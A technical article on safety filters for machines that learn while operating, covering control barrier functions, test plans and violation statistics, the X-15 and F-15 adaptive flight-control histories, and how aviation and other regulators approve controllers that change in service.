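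An unexpected gust or slope can push the machine into a state from which no safe plan exists. The usual fix is to let the plan break the state limits by as little as possible. This always gives an input, but not necessarily one that brings the machine back. Wabersich and Zeilinger guarantee a return by tightening the state limits a little more at each future step of the plan and heavily penalizing plans that end outside the terminal set. The total violation in the best plan then shrinks from one step to the next until an ordinary safe plan exists again. The actuator limits stay fixed throughout.

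The method guarantees that the modeled system will recover from a violation once the disturbance has passed. It does not prevent the violation, and if the model is wrong, the violation may not shrink. The demonstrations are numerical simulations of a two-state linear system and a vehicle. A designer using this method on an uncertain machine still needs an error margin in the plan, and should treat every use of the recovery mode as a violation to investigate.

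### Why safe driving produces uninformative data

A filter that allows for weak brakes starts braking early and gently, partly because its error bound for hard braking is wide. It therefore collects almost none of the hard-braking data it would need to narrow that bound and rule out weak brakes.

The filter does not need a complete model of the machine, which makes the conflict milder than it first appears. Castañeda's tests collect data only in the direction that restores safety. The filter needs data on how well the car brakes, but not on its top acceleration, as long as it allows for that uncertainty. Brake tests also increase the distance to the car ahead, although they would be dangerous too if another car were following close behind.

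The engineer can calculate in advance how much distance a test in another direction will use up. Suppose the car drives at the leader's speed and tests its engine with a command of 1 m/s² for one second. If the slope may add another 1 m/s², the car may end up 2 m/s faster than the leader and 1 m closer. These changes lower h by 4.6 m. The brakes can handle a closing speed of 2 m/s even in the worst case, so they can then keep h from falling further. The test is safe if h is at least 4.6 m beforehand.

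### Reinforcement learning under a filter

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to stay safe while gathering data because the controller improves by trying inputs with unknown results. A safety filter between the learner and the machine can block dangerous inputs. Cheng and colleagues (2019) did this in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, using a Gaussian process to estimate the model error. They also trained a neural network to reproduce the filter's past corrections, so that the learner's proposed inputs would need less correction.

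Emam and colleagues point out three weaknesses of that design. Its filter is a quadratic program only if h is a linear function of the state plus a constant, which is true of the car's h but not of the h for a round obstacle. The network that imitates the filter may be wrong, which can mislead the learner. And the learner does not account for the filter's corrections, so it may credit a good result to a dangerous command that the machine never carried out.

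Their own method trains the learner through the filter, as BarrierNet does, so the learner evaluates the command the machine actually received. This makes learning more efficient, but safety still depends on the filter's error bound and on the slack variable staying at zero. The filter also has to run fast enough. If the learner issues commands only rarely, Emam and colleagues suggest holding each command while the filter recomputes its correction more often.

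Training on simulated data reduces the number of trials on the real machine. Emam and colleagues start simulated runs from recorded states, under the same filter, and keep them short because model errors accumulate. Cohen and Belta also use a model to learn about states the machine has not visited, while a barrier-based correction keeps the machine in the safe set (*Safe Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions*, 2021). Simulated data can improve the controller for the current model, but only measurements from the real machine can show whether that model is right.

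Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2022), in *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function*, use predictive control to guard the system while they train a barrier function. They start with a cautious barrier function designed by hand and train a neural network to enlarge its safe set. Every few steps, the software simulates how the machine would move next under the partly trained filter. If the simulation reaches an unsafe state, the software stores that state as an unsafe example, and a predictive controller takes over. The network can therefore learn from unsafe states without the machine having to enter them.

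This works only as well as the model. Dai and colleagues assume an accurate model and train offline, so their method does not protect a machine whose brakes are weaker than expected. Their predictive controller plans 20 steps ahead with no terminal safe set. For the car closing at 10 m/s, a controller of this type with a one-second horizon would accept h = 4.4 m, since full braking keeps h positive for that second. The car needs 6.4 m, so it would end up 2 m outside the safe set.

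A controller's final score doesn't show how often it violated limits while learning. If a learner violates a limit in 30 of its first 50 runs and in none of the next 950, it can have a perfect record in its final tests and an average violation rate of 3%, but the early violations might have destroyed a real machine. A fair account covers every run from the first command after switch-on, including runs that the team stopped early. It gives the lowest h and the time outside the safe set for each run, and counts the steps on which the filter had no solution, used its slack or called the backup.

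### A start-up procedure

The following order lets a machine collect data without relying on what it has yet to learn. The numbers are for the car.

1. Define the initial safe region from physical limits. With a worst-case push of 1 m/s² and brakes that reach 2.45 m/s², the car needs h ≥ 0 at closing speeds up to 2.61 m/s, and h ≥ (c − 2.61)²/2.9 above that. Start well inside this region, at the leader's speed.
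2. Test the backup before switching on any learned component. Full braking should reach 2.45 m/s² on the worst permitted surface, and its delay should be part of the calculation. The backup should not depend on the learned model or on the optimisation finding a solution.
3. Drive with the robust filter and a γ that keeps its condition feasible. Let the estimator run, but do not let it affect the filter yet. Compare its predictions and error bounds with the measurements.
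4. Collect the data that the next relaxation depends on. To narrow the bounds on slope and brake strength, the car needs measurements while coasting and at several braking levels, up to the hardest braking that the relaxed filter may command. Before each test, check that the backup would still work if the test went as badly as the current bound allows.
5. Relax one limit at a time, and only if new measurements that played no part in setting the smaller bound stay within it. Then recompute the safe region with the actuator limits. If the bound on the push shrinks from 1 to 0.4 m/s², the permitted closing speed at the boundary rises from 2.61 to 3.69 m/s. The distance needed at a closing speed of 10 m/s falls from 18.8 to 9.7 m.
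6. Return to the original bound if a residual exceeds the current one, if no parameter value fits the data, or if the load, tyres or surface may have changed. If the filter has no solution, uses its slack or loses a sensor it needs, apply the backup at once.

The car may no longer have enough distance left to return to the original bound. Suppose it is closing at 10 m/s with h = 9.7 m when the road steepens and the push rises to the original limit of 1 m/s². Even with full braking, it ends up 9.1 m outside the safe set. Before step 5, the engineer therefore has to show either that the car can still meet the original bound from every state the relaxed filter allows, or that the error cannot grow back that fast. Below a closing speed of 2.61 m/s, the original and relaxed regions are the same, so the car can return to the original bound at any time. A cautious engineer keeps the car below that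 speed until a survey of the route has ruled out a sudden steep descent.

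## Testing the learning period in simulation, on hardware and in flight

The start-up procedure relies on proofs and calculations that assume the car's filter recomputes the command continuously, its brakes respond at once and its sensors are exact. The tests have to include the gaps between updates, the brake delay and the sensor errors, and they should concentrate on the moments when the estimates are least accurate.

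### What the proofs leave out

A digital filter computes a command, holds it for a fixed time T and then computes the next one. Suppose the car follows at the leader's speed of 20 m/s, exactly on the boundary, with γ = 1 per second. Just after an update, the leader brakes at 8 m/s². A continuous filter would keep h at zero, because the barrier condition contains the leader's current speed. With ten updates a second, the car keeps its old command for 0.1 seconds, and in that time h falls by

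8 × 0.1²/2 = 0.04 m.

The filter then starts to brake, but h falls a little further in each following interval and reaches −0.20 m after 1.3 seconds. The barrier condition holds at every update. At 100 updates a second, the lowest value of h is −0.02 m.

*Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) adds a margin to the barrier condition for the error that can build up between updates. For the car, let M be the fastest rate at which dh/dt can fall while the command is fixed. It is 8 m/s² here, or more if the car itself is accelerating. If h_k is the value at the last update, then a time t later

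h(t) ≥ h_k(1 − γt) − Mt²/2.

Raising the required dh/dt by MT/2 turns the last term into +Mt(T − t)/2, which is never negative before the next update, so h stays at or above zero if T is at most 1/γ. At ten updates a second, the margin is 0.4 m/s, which increases the following distance by 0.4 m for γ = 1 and by 2 m for γ = 0.2. At 100 updates a second, the increase is a tenth as large, so a faster computer may be preferable to a longer following distance.

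*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with State and Input Dependent Safety Constraints* (2024) replaces the condition on dh/dt with a limit on how much h may change from one update to the next, again with a margin for the time between updates. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that, without a margin, the state still stays in a somewhat larger set if the updates are frequent enough.

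Delay does more damage. If the same car's brakes respond half a second late, h falls to −3.1 m, even with continuous updates. The usual remedy is to predict the car's state when the command will take effect, using the commands already on their way to the brakes. If the car can also measure the leader's deceleration, prediction limits the fall to 1 m. No controller can prevent that remaining loss, because it happens before the first braking command arrives. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) therefore has to assume that the machine stays safe for the length of the first delay. The predictor also uses the model, so errors in the model make the prediction less accurate.

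A late correction also has to be larger, and it may exceed what the actuators can deliver. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) combines a predictor with limits on both state and input, and derives a formula for when the resulting filter has a solution, using adaptive cruise control with delayed actuators as an example. The analysis must also cover the backup controller. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020) computes the set that a backup can protect when it, too, updates only at fixed intervals.

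### Errors in the measured state

The filter also needs an accurate measurement of the machine's position. If the car's radar reads 0.5 m too long, the car settles 0.5 m outside the safe set whatever the value of γ.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, assume a bound ε on the difference between the estimated state x̂ and the true one. Their filter requires

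∇h·f(x̂) + ∇h·g(x̂)u − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖) ≥ −γh(x̂).

The constants L₁, L₂ and L₃ limit how quickly ∇h·f, γh and ∇h·g change between states. For the car with γ = 1 per second, L₁ is 1, L₂ is 2.06 and L₃ is zero, because the brakes have the same effect on h in every state. An error in the state of up to 0.5 (metres and metres per second combined) requires a margin of 1.5 m/s, which makes the car follow 1.5 m farther back.

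The same condition gives the largest measurement error allowed at each state before the filter may run out of safe inputs. Dean and colleagues use this limit to decide where to collect training images for a camera that estimates the state. States with the lowest limits need the most images. In their error model, part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of training images near a state, so halving that part takes four times as many images.

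The team tested the method on a simulated Segway with a virtual camera that delivered 15 frames a second. The software learned to estimate position and pitch from 800 labelled images. An ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the measurement-robust filter, with ε = 0.2, kept it inside. The largest estimation error in that run was 0.201, just above ε, so the theorem did not strictly cover it. The team also estimated the L constants by comparing neighbouring points on a grid, which can miss a steeper change between them. They left trials on a real Segway for later.

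Every test should also include two smaller effects, late commands and the delay from numerical differentiation. If the optimisation takes too long, the old command stays in force for another interval. At ten updates a second, one missed deadline raises the initial fall in the braking example from 4 cm to 16 cm. The engineer should therefore log the longest solution time on the machine's own computer, since the average doesn't show whether any deadline was missed. Numerical differentiation adds delay because a slope averaged over the last second describes the motion half a second ago. A simulation that gives the estimator exact derivatives leaves out both the noise and this delay, so it will make any learning method look better than it is.

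### A test plan for the learning period

Ordinary test drives spend most of their time in easy conditions with a settled estimate. These five tests create the difficult cases on purpose.

| Test | Set-up for the car | Sign of a faulty design |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | No stored data, 10% downhill slope from the first instant, lowest permitted h | h falls below zero before the estimate is useful |
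| Worst initial estimate | Estimate set for a 10% climb, road descends at 10% | Violation, or steps without a solution |
| Abrupt change | Estimate settles on a 3% slope, then the road steepens to 10% | Error bound widens too late |
| Uninformative data | An hour of cruising, then the hardest permitted braking | Bound on brake strength narrowed while cruising |
| Lost measurements | Radar off for one second while the leader brakes | Car keeps its last command |

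The sign of the initial estimation error matters as much as its size. In Kamaldar's car simulation, an estimate that makes the car brake too much does not endanger safety, so a test that starts with such an estimate is weak evidence of safety during the learning period. The simplest approach is to test errors of both signs.

The effect of the abrupt change depends on its timing. A road that steepens while the car has 40 m to spare does no harm, so the engineer should trigger the change when h is near its lowest permitted value, repeat it during hard braking, and then try a second change before the estimator has recovered from the first. The size of the change must come from the physical limit the designer used to calculate the reserve distance.

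The car's reaction to losing the radar has to be decided beforehand. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the car keeps cruising for the second without radar, h falls by 4 m. If the car instead brakes at 6 m/s² as soon as the signal disappears, h rises by 9.8 m, because the car slows down and needs a smaller gap. Full braking for every missing reading would be unpleasant, and dangerous with another car close behind. With 1 m in reserve, the car can wait half a second before braking.

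Tests should also cover the return of the signal. If the gap is now 4 m shorter than at the last reading, software that divides this difference by a time step of 0.01 seconds gets a rate of −400 m/s. One such sample can ruin an estimate that took minutes to learn.

Each test should run with sampling, delay and sensor noise switched on. Some failures occur only when conditions combine, such as a cold start with brakes that respond late.

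### What to record

The lowest value of h shows how severe the worst moment was. It should come from an independent reference sensor that samples faster than the filter. Otherwise the record will contain the same errors as the filter's own estimate. The time spent outside the safe set distinguishes a car that dips to −0.5 m for an instant from one that drives there for ten minutes, even though both have the same lowest h.

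The log should also give the state at each step on which the filter had no solution. A run can include such steps without a violation, perhaps because the leader happened to accelerate. Recording them can alert an engineer to the problem before it causes a violation.

The engineer should plot coverage, the share of runs in which the bound contained the true error, against time, because an overall figure hides misses that cluster after switch-on or an abrupt change. To do this, the engineer aligns all runs at the switch-on or the change and calculates coverage at each instant.

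In simulation, the true error is known exactly, but on hardware, testers must reconstruct it from measurements. They can do this after the run, when smoothing can use later samples as well as earlier ones, which removes most of the lag the estimator had during the drive.

### What runs without a violation show

If each run has a probability p of a violation, the chance of n runs in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time is

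p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the upper limit at 95% confidence.

| Runs, none with a violation | Violation rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 runs, the limit is close to 3/n. Tonkens and colleagues reported ten successful flights past a newly discovered obstacle, which is still compatible with a failure rate of one flight in four. Even a 1% chance of a violation per run may be far too high, because a delivery vehicle that makes 100 trips a day would then average one violation a day.

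The formula assumes independent runs under service conditions, so 300 repeats of one braking profile provide little evidence about any other. The five tests above are meant to find cases in which the design fails. They are harder than normal driving, so their results do not give a violation rate for it, and engineers should report them separately from randomly chosen runs.

Retuning also resets the count of runs. If the car fails on run 200 and the team changes the filter, the earlier runs no longer count because they tested a different filter. Choosing the best of several settings also makes its passing runs weaker evidence. If nine settings each violate the limit in half of all runs, and each gets three runs, the chance that at least one passes all three is 70%. The truck tests had this design, but luck probably doesn't explain their results, because the settings that passed were exactly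 those that added the most distance.

The measured values of h give more information than a count of passes. Ten runs whose lowest h is between 2.8 and 3.2 m are more reassuring than ten whose lowest h is 2 cm. But calculating a probability from these lowest values requires assuming how they are distributed, and rare events such as a lost signal may follow a different distribution.

### From simulation to hardware

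Simulation with the filter's own model is the right place to find programming errors and states for which the filter has no solution. It is also the only place where an engineer can let the car crash several thousand times. It cannot show that the error bound is right, because the designer chose the error used in the simulation. However, a violation in simulation disproves the safety claim for every machine the model describes.

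The truck team found that using an error recorded on the real machine makes the simulation more realistic, but a new filter may produce commands that the recording does not cover. The next step is to connect the simulator to the real actuators and computer.

Hardware tests of the adaptive controller for the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft of the 1960s, revealed problems that earlier tests could not have shown. Engineers had already studied the design on analog computers and flown a system with the same concept on an F-101 fighter. They then connected the controller's electronics to a simulator with a full-size copy of the X-15's control system. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), problems appeared at once because the linkages had much more lost motion than those of the F-101.

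Restricted tests on the complete machine, such as having a truck follow a recorded leader, add the actual delay, friction and sensor noise. They usually have to stop short of the most dangerous states, and few are run because they are expensive. Flight or road trials add the surroundings and the human operator, both of which can behave in ways nobody thought to simulate. The two NASA programmes below are examples. Neither aircraft had a barrier-function filter, so their records are evidence about adaptation in service, not about the theorems.

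### The X-15

The X-15 flew from dense air to the edge of space, so the effect of its control surfaces varied widely during a flight. The third X-15 carried an adaptive controller called the MH-96, which adjusted its gain, the strength of its response to an error in the aircraft's rotation, rather than learning a model. It raised the gain until the control surfaces just began to oscillate, then kept the oscillation below a set size. In thin air, where the surfaces had almost no effect, the gain rose to its maximum.

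The system worked well for most of the programme. It flew 65 times from December 1961, at altitudes of up to 108 km. NASA found that the aircraft responded to the pilot in nearly the same way at almost all aerodynamic flight conditions, and that designers had not needed accurate aerodynamic data in advance. NASA also found that pilot commands and stray signals could reduce the gain at the wrong time, and that the gain could rise above the stable level, which led to growing oscillations.

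On 15 November 1967 the aircraft broke up and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the flight:

- One minute after launch, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc. It disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes.
- Twenty-one seconds later, Adams reported warning lights for the flight-data computer and instruments. The pitch and roll dampers later disengaged.
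- The aircraft drifted in yaw. Adams switched to direct control of the small steering rockets and used an attitude display that had two modes. The evidence suggests that he read it in the wrong one.
- Nearly four minutes after launch, he reported a spin. The ground controller's next message was about the experiment and its camera.
- After three turns, the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 went into a self-sustaining oscillation and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. Seventeen seconds after that, the aircraft began to break up.

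Barshi and colleagues trace the start of the accident to arcing in equipment that nobody had tested for the environment at altitude, not to the adaptive controller, the MH-96. They conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. But they attribute the destruction of the aircraft to the loads from the MH-96's oscillation. The system had a known tendency to oscillate at or near its maximum gain, and its design let a fault in the controller interfere with the pilot's control. Adams was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he changed to the other stick, and doing so would probably have prevented the oscillation.

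Shorter accounts of the accident differ in emphasis. A late-2016 Edwards Air Force Base caption to the photograph *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that blames a "stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller" and mentions no other cause. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* says that the controller contributed to the accident, which fits the detailed reconstruction better. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also examines the power, flight-control and instrument failures together. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky) reproduced the aircraft's anomalous behaviour with a detailed model of the MH-96, so simulation could show the problem once somebody knew which circumstances to simulate.

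This aircraft was not lost on any of its 64 earlier flights. By the formula above, that record was compatible with a loss rate of up to 4.6% per flight. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reports that, as of 2014, the X-15 accident was the only aerospace accident with loss of crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Few crewed vehicles have carried such a system, so that lone accident is weak evidence of how safe the next vehicle will be.

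### The F-15

NASA later flew neural networks on a heavily modified F-15 in its Intelligent Flight Control System programme. The programme had two generations of networks, and a NASA fact sheet describes both as online learning. The first was meant to map how simulated failures changed the aircraft's aerodynamics and pass this information to the flight controller. In 2006 the aircraft flew with a network that learned in real time, as Bomben, Smolka and colleagues (2006) describe in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*.

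*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) gives the results for one type of failure. The controller compared the aircraft's motion with that of a well-behaved reference aircraft. Three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, adjusted its commands 80 times a second to reduce the difference. The engineers limited the size of the network weights and added a dead zone, so that the networks ignored errors below 120% of those seen in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres. A separate flight-critical processor enforced limits and monitored the system.

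For the test, software froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. Pulling the stick then rolled the aircraft more than it pitched it. Two pilots flew in formation and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. These are the ratings for precise tracking:

| Left stabilator | Pilot A, no adaptation | Pilot A, adaptation | Pilot B, no adaptation | Pilot B, adaptation |
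|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2 | not listed | 2 | not listed |
| Frozen at trim | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Frozen 2° from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Frozen 4° from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in both |

Adaptation brought no consistent improvement. It generally made the pitch response quicker, and in one of Pilot A's flights it reduced the unwanted roll by about 30%. But in two of Pilot B's flights it introduced a roll oscillation between pilot and aircraft.

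To find the cause, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes froze the weights at their final values and put them into a linear model of the aircraft. The pitch network had learned to respond to roll commands, which distorted the roll response. Changing one roll weight from −0.15 to −0.5 would have corrected this. The weight did not change because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even during the oscillation. The dead zone was meant to prevent learning from noise, but it also stopped the network from correcting a fault that the pilot could plainly feel. A smaller dead zone would have allowed the correction but made the system more sensitive to small errors.

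Formation flying is mostly a pitch task, so it gave the roll network little to learn from. The pilots also unknowingly moved the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll, an input few test plans would include. This correlated pitch and roll in the data.

The pilots were learning as well. Pilot A's rating for the same failure improved from 5 to 3 with the network switched off, because he had more practice. If the flights with adaptation had all come last, this improvement would have looked like an effect of the network. When tests involve people, engineers should therefore mix the two conditions in random order and, where it is safe, not tell the pilot which one is active. NASA later redesigned the controller to make the oscillations less likely and reported better performance in flight.

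The 2026 drone flights by Pan and colleagues and by Tonkens and colleagues tested learning filters on much smaller machines. They measured h directly, which neither NASA programme did, and the consequences of a collision were minor. The flights show that the software can run fast enough for a real machine and that its error bounds are useful in real wind. However, the wind trial by Pan and colleagues included only five flights per filter, and even five flights without a violation would still be consistent with a violation rate of up to 45%.

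## Approving a controller that changes in service

Test results describe a controller as it was during the tests. If it keeps learning after approval, its behaviour may differ a month later, and the approval body has to decide how far the old results still apply. Aviation authorities have examined this question in the most detail but have so far mostly postponed deciding it.

### Learned and learning systems

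The US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft and their equipment, distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024. A learned system stays fixed in operation. Its developer trains it beforehand, shows that it is safe, and repeats the safety work for every new version. A learning system keeps changing in operation, so nobody can qualify each version, and the safety case has to cover the learning process itself.

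By this definition, a pretrained module is learned, while the adaptive and online methods are learning systems. The boundary is less clear for simple estimators. A truck's payload estimator is fixed code that adjusts one number within known limits, so an engineer can check the controller at every value in that range. Nobody can check every combination of the 122 weights in the network that Sweatland and colleagues trained during operation. An applicant could reasonably argue that one approval covers everything the payload estimator can do, although the roadmap does not discuss this case.

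The roadmap does not prohibit learning systems, but it gives assurance methods for them a lower priority. In 2024, the FAA expected work on those methods to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years, until at least the second half of 2027. It thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. It also suggested that learning systems might need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or repeated certification. The FAA planned to update the roadmap periodically, but there appears to be no later version.

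In either case, the FAA treats AI as an algorithm and holds its designer and maintainer accountable unless the law assigns that responsibility elsewhere. A manufacturer therefore cannot excuse a violation by saying that the controller learned the behaviour after delivery.

### What the aviation standards cover

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment) are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. According to a committee presentation of the seventh draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and requires training to end before the system enters service. The presentation lists this exclusion of online learning among the ways the standard limits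 risk.

The first issue of ED-324 also limits how much harm a failure may cause. Aviation assigns software a design assurance level from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. ED-324 goes no higher than level C, for "major" failures. A primary flight controller on an airliner would exceed that limit even with a frozen model. The FAA says level D may be appropriate on a small drone for a system whose failure could cause loss of control. The first approved learned controllers are therefore more likely to fly on small drones than on airliners.

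The standard, ED-324, is late. An older copy of EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave a target of 31 December 2025, and the August 2025 presentation gave June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists the standard as under development, and the current *WG-114* page shows a draft due on 31 December 2026. The first ballot at SAE alone produced about 1,800 comments. A second issue of the standard is to cover further techniques such as reinforcement learning, and a report on what that would require is due in June 2027.

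In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, guidance that applicants can use in certification projects until formal rules exist. In November 2025, it published a rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that a second one, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

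In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and operations in which the human user may be remote or absent. Adding reinforcement learning does not settle whether a controller may learn in flight, because a controller trained this way in a simulator can stay fixed once it is in service. EASA's announcements of these documents describe no approval route for learning that continues in operation.

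An applicant who wants to use such a controller in a critical function therefore has to agree on project-specific criteria with the regulator. The FAA handles this through issue papers and special conditions, and EASA through certification review items. Both agencies encourage applicants to start these discussions early.

### Freezing the learned part

The simplest route is to let the machine record data but not learn from them. Engineers retrain the model on the ground, test the new version and submit it for approval. The FAA describes this cycle for learned systems and points out that the safety work limits how often a developer can issue an update.

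The main argument for freezing the controller is that the evidence is repeatable. If 300 test runs use one version, the results all apply to the controller that customers receive. After an incident, investigators can feed the recorded measurements into the same version and reproduce its commands. If every car learns separately, 1,000 cars soon have 1,000 different controllers, and investigators can reproduce an incident only if the car also recorded its estimates at that moment.

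Freezing also protects the controller from bad data in service, such as the false closing rate that appears when a radar signal returns after a gap. The FAA warns that a learning system may adapt in a way that makes it less safe than it was originally.

The argument against freezing the model is that the machine keeps changing. Suppose a car's brakes lose 1% of their strength each month. The team installs an update once a year, and each update takes six months from data collection to approval. Just before the next update arrives, the car's model is based on data that are 18 months old, so its error bound has to allow for an 18% loss of braking. At the boundary with a closing speed of 5 m/s, the filter commands braking of 3.4 m/s² instead of 2.8 m/s², which is 22% harder than necessary if the brakes are still fresh. If the team installs an update every three months and each takes three months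 from data collection to approval, the bound only has to cover a 6% loss.

In general, the bound has to cover the drift rate multiplied by the sum of the update interval and the approval time, so faster approval allows a less conservative bound. But no update cycle can keep up with a payload that changes with every trip. A frozen model has to cover the whole range of payloads, and this worst-case design makes an empty truck brake more than necessary.

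### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a medical-device manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, their likely benefits and risks, and the methods for developing and testing them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

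For the car, such a plan could allow the brake coefficient to take any value between 0.8 and 1. It would specify which braking tests must support a new value and how closely the predictions must match fresh measurements. The regulator would need evidence that the controller is safe across the range, but the car would only have to guard against the uncertainty around its current value. New brake hardware or a different type of model would fall outside the plan. The method suits changes that an engineer can describe beforehand, such as most parameter updates, but not a network that may learn any function of the state.

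The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, but under Article 43, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires limiting feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The shortage of hard-braking data under a cautious safety filter is a related problem.

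The Act affects aircraft mainly through aviation law. Its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation (EASA, 2026). According to EASA's summary, NPA 2025-07 responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. That section includes Article 15, so aviation rules have to address feedback loops. The exemption for changes planned in advance is in Article 43, outside that section, so it does not automatically apply to aviation.

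### Letting a function adapt behind an approved monitor

Run-time assurance leaves the adaptive function unapproved and limits what it can do. An approved monitor checks the machine's behavior and switches to an approved backup before the adaptive function can cause a safety violation. ASTM International's standard practice F3269 describes this arrangement for aircraft functions that are too complex to verify by conventional methods. The separate processor that enforced limits on the neural networks in NASA's F-15 was a related safeguard.

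The safety argument must hold for any command the adaptive function might issue, so it does not depend on what the function has learned. It then depends on three claims about the monitor, and the car example shows how much each one matters. As in the start-up procedure, the slope may reduce the backup's braking from 2.45 m/s² to as little as 1.45 m/s². The car is closing at 5 m/s.

The monitor's model must accurately describe the whole situation, including other vehicles. The car can stay in the safe set behind a leader at constant speed if the backup takes over at h = 2.0 m. But suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s and the leader brakes to a stop at 8 m/s². The leader needs 25 m to stop and the following car needs 138 m, so the gap must be at least 113 m to avoid a collision. The 1.8-second rule requires only 36 m, and a monitor whose model assumes a constant leader speed would accept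 that gap.

The error bound must contain the true error. On a 15% descent, a backup that takes over at h = 2.0 m leaves the car about 3.2 m outside the safe set, even though the monitor and the backup both work as designed.

The switching time has to include detection, computation, the handover and the delay of the brakes. Until the brakes act, the adaptive function may be doing the worst thing possible. Suppose it can accelerate the car at 2 m/s², so that the total with the slope is 3 m/s². In a time T, the closing speed rises by 3T and h falls by

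5T + 1.5T² + 5.4T.

The backup then has to stop a faster car from a smaller h. The monitor has to act at h = 3.6 m instead of 2.0 m if switching takes 0.1 seconds, and at 10.8 m if it takes 0.5 seconds. For this car, faster switching saves more distance than most improvements to the model would.

These thresholds also limit what the car can gain from learning. If an estimator could establish that the slope's push never exceeds 0.4 m/s², the 10.8 m threshold could fall to 6.5 m. But once the monitor uses that estimate, the estimator becomes part of the approved safety function and needs the same scrutiny. An unapproved function can learn to drive more smoothly or efficiently within the thresholds, but it must not change them. Near the boundary, run-time assurance therefore remains as conservative as a worst-case design.

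The FAA lists run-time assurance as a research topic, and only for learned systems. It asks three questions: whether the designer built the evaluation model correctly, why a backup that can guarantee safety is not the primary system, and how much confidence in that guarantee is enough. The second question is easy to answer for the car, because the backup would be a poor cruise control.

The backup can also create a hazard when the monitor triggers it unnecessarily. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm and the monitor runs 100 checks a second, the car brakes for no reason about once every 2.8 hours. US aviation rules require a system to perform its intended function and to avoid unacceptable hazards. The monitor helps meet only the second requirement, so the applicant still needs evidence that the adaptive function works as intended.

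### What an assessor should request

For a frozen controller, the assessor should request:

- The exact version of the software and its learned weights, with evidence that nothing in operation can change them.
- The range of loads, speeds, slopes and surfaces that the developer expects over the product's life, and the method for noticing when the machine leaves it.
- The largest errors on data that played no part in training, listed by operating region.
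- The expected rate of wear or drift, the greatest permitted age of the model, and the calculation that turns both into an error bound.
- For each update, a full set of results for the new version and a list of the conditions in which it performs worse than the old one.
- A plan for monitoring the residual in service, with a limit at which the operator must withdraw the model, and a tested way to return to an earlier version or a robust filter.

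If the applicant wants changes approved in advance, the assessor also needs the permitted range of each change, evidence that the controller is safe across that range, and acceptance tests that the developer cannot alter afterwards.

For an adaptive function behind a monitor, the request should include:

- A proof or exhaustive calculation that the backup keeps h at or above zero from every state in which the monitor may hand over, with the real actuator limits.
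- The physical source of the monitor's error bound, and evidence that the adaptive function cannot change the bound, the monitor's code or its data.
- The longest switching time measured on the final hardware, from the first sign of danger to the response of the actuators, with the computer under its heaviest load.
- Tests in which engineers replace the adaptive function with a program that issues the most harmful commands it can, including full throttle, rapid reversals and no output at all. These tests are repeatable because they involve no learning.
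- A list of the sensors, power supplies and software that the adaptive function shares with the monitor or the backup. If both rely on one radar, a single fault can mislead both.
- The rate of handovers in representative operation, including false alarms, and an assessment of the harm that the backup manoeuvre can cause.
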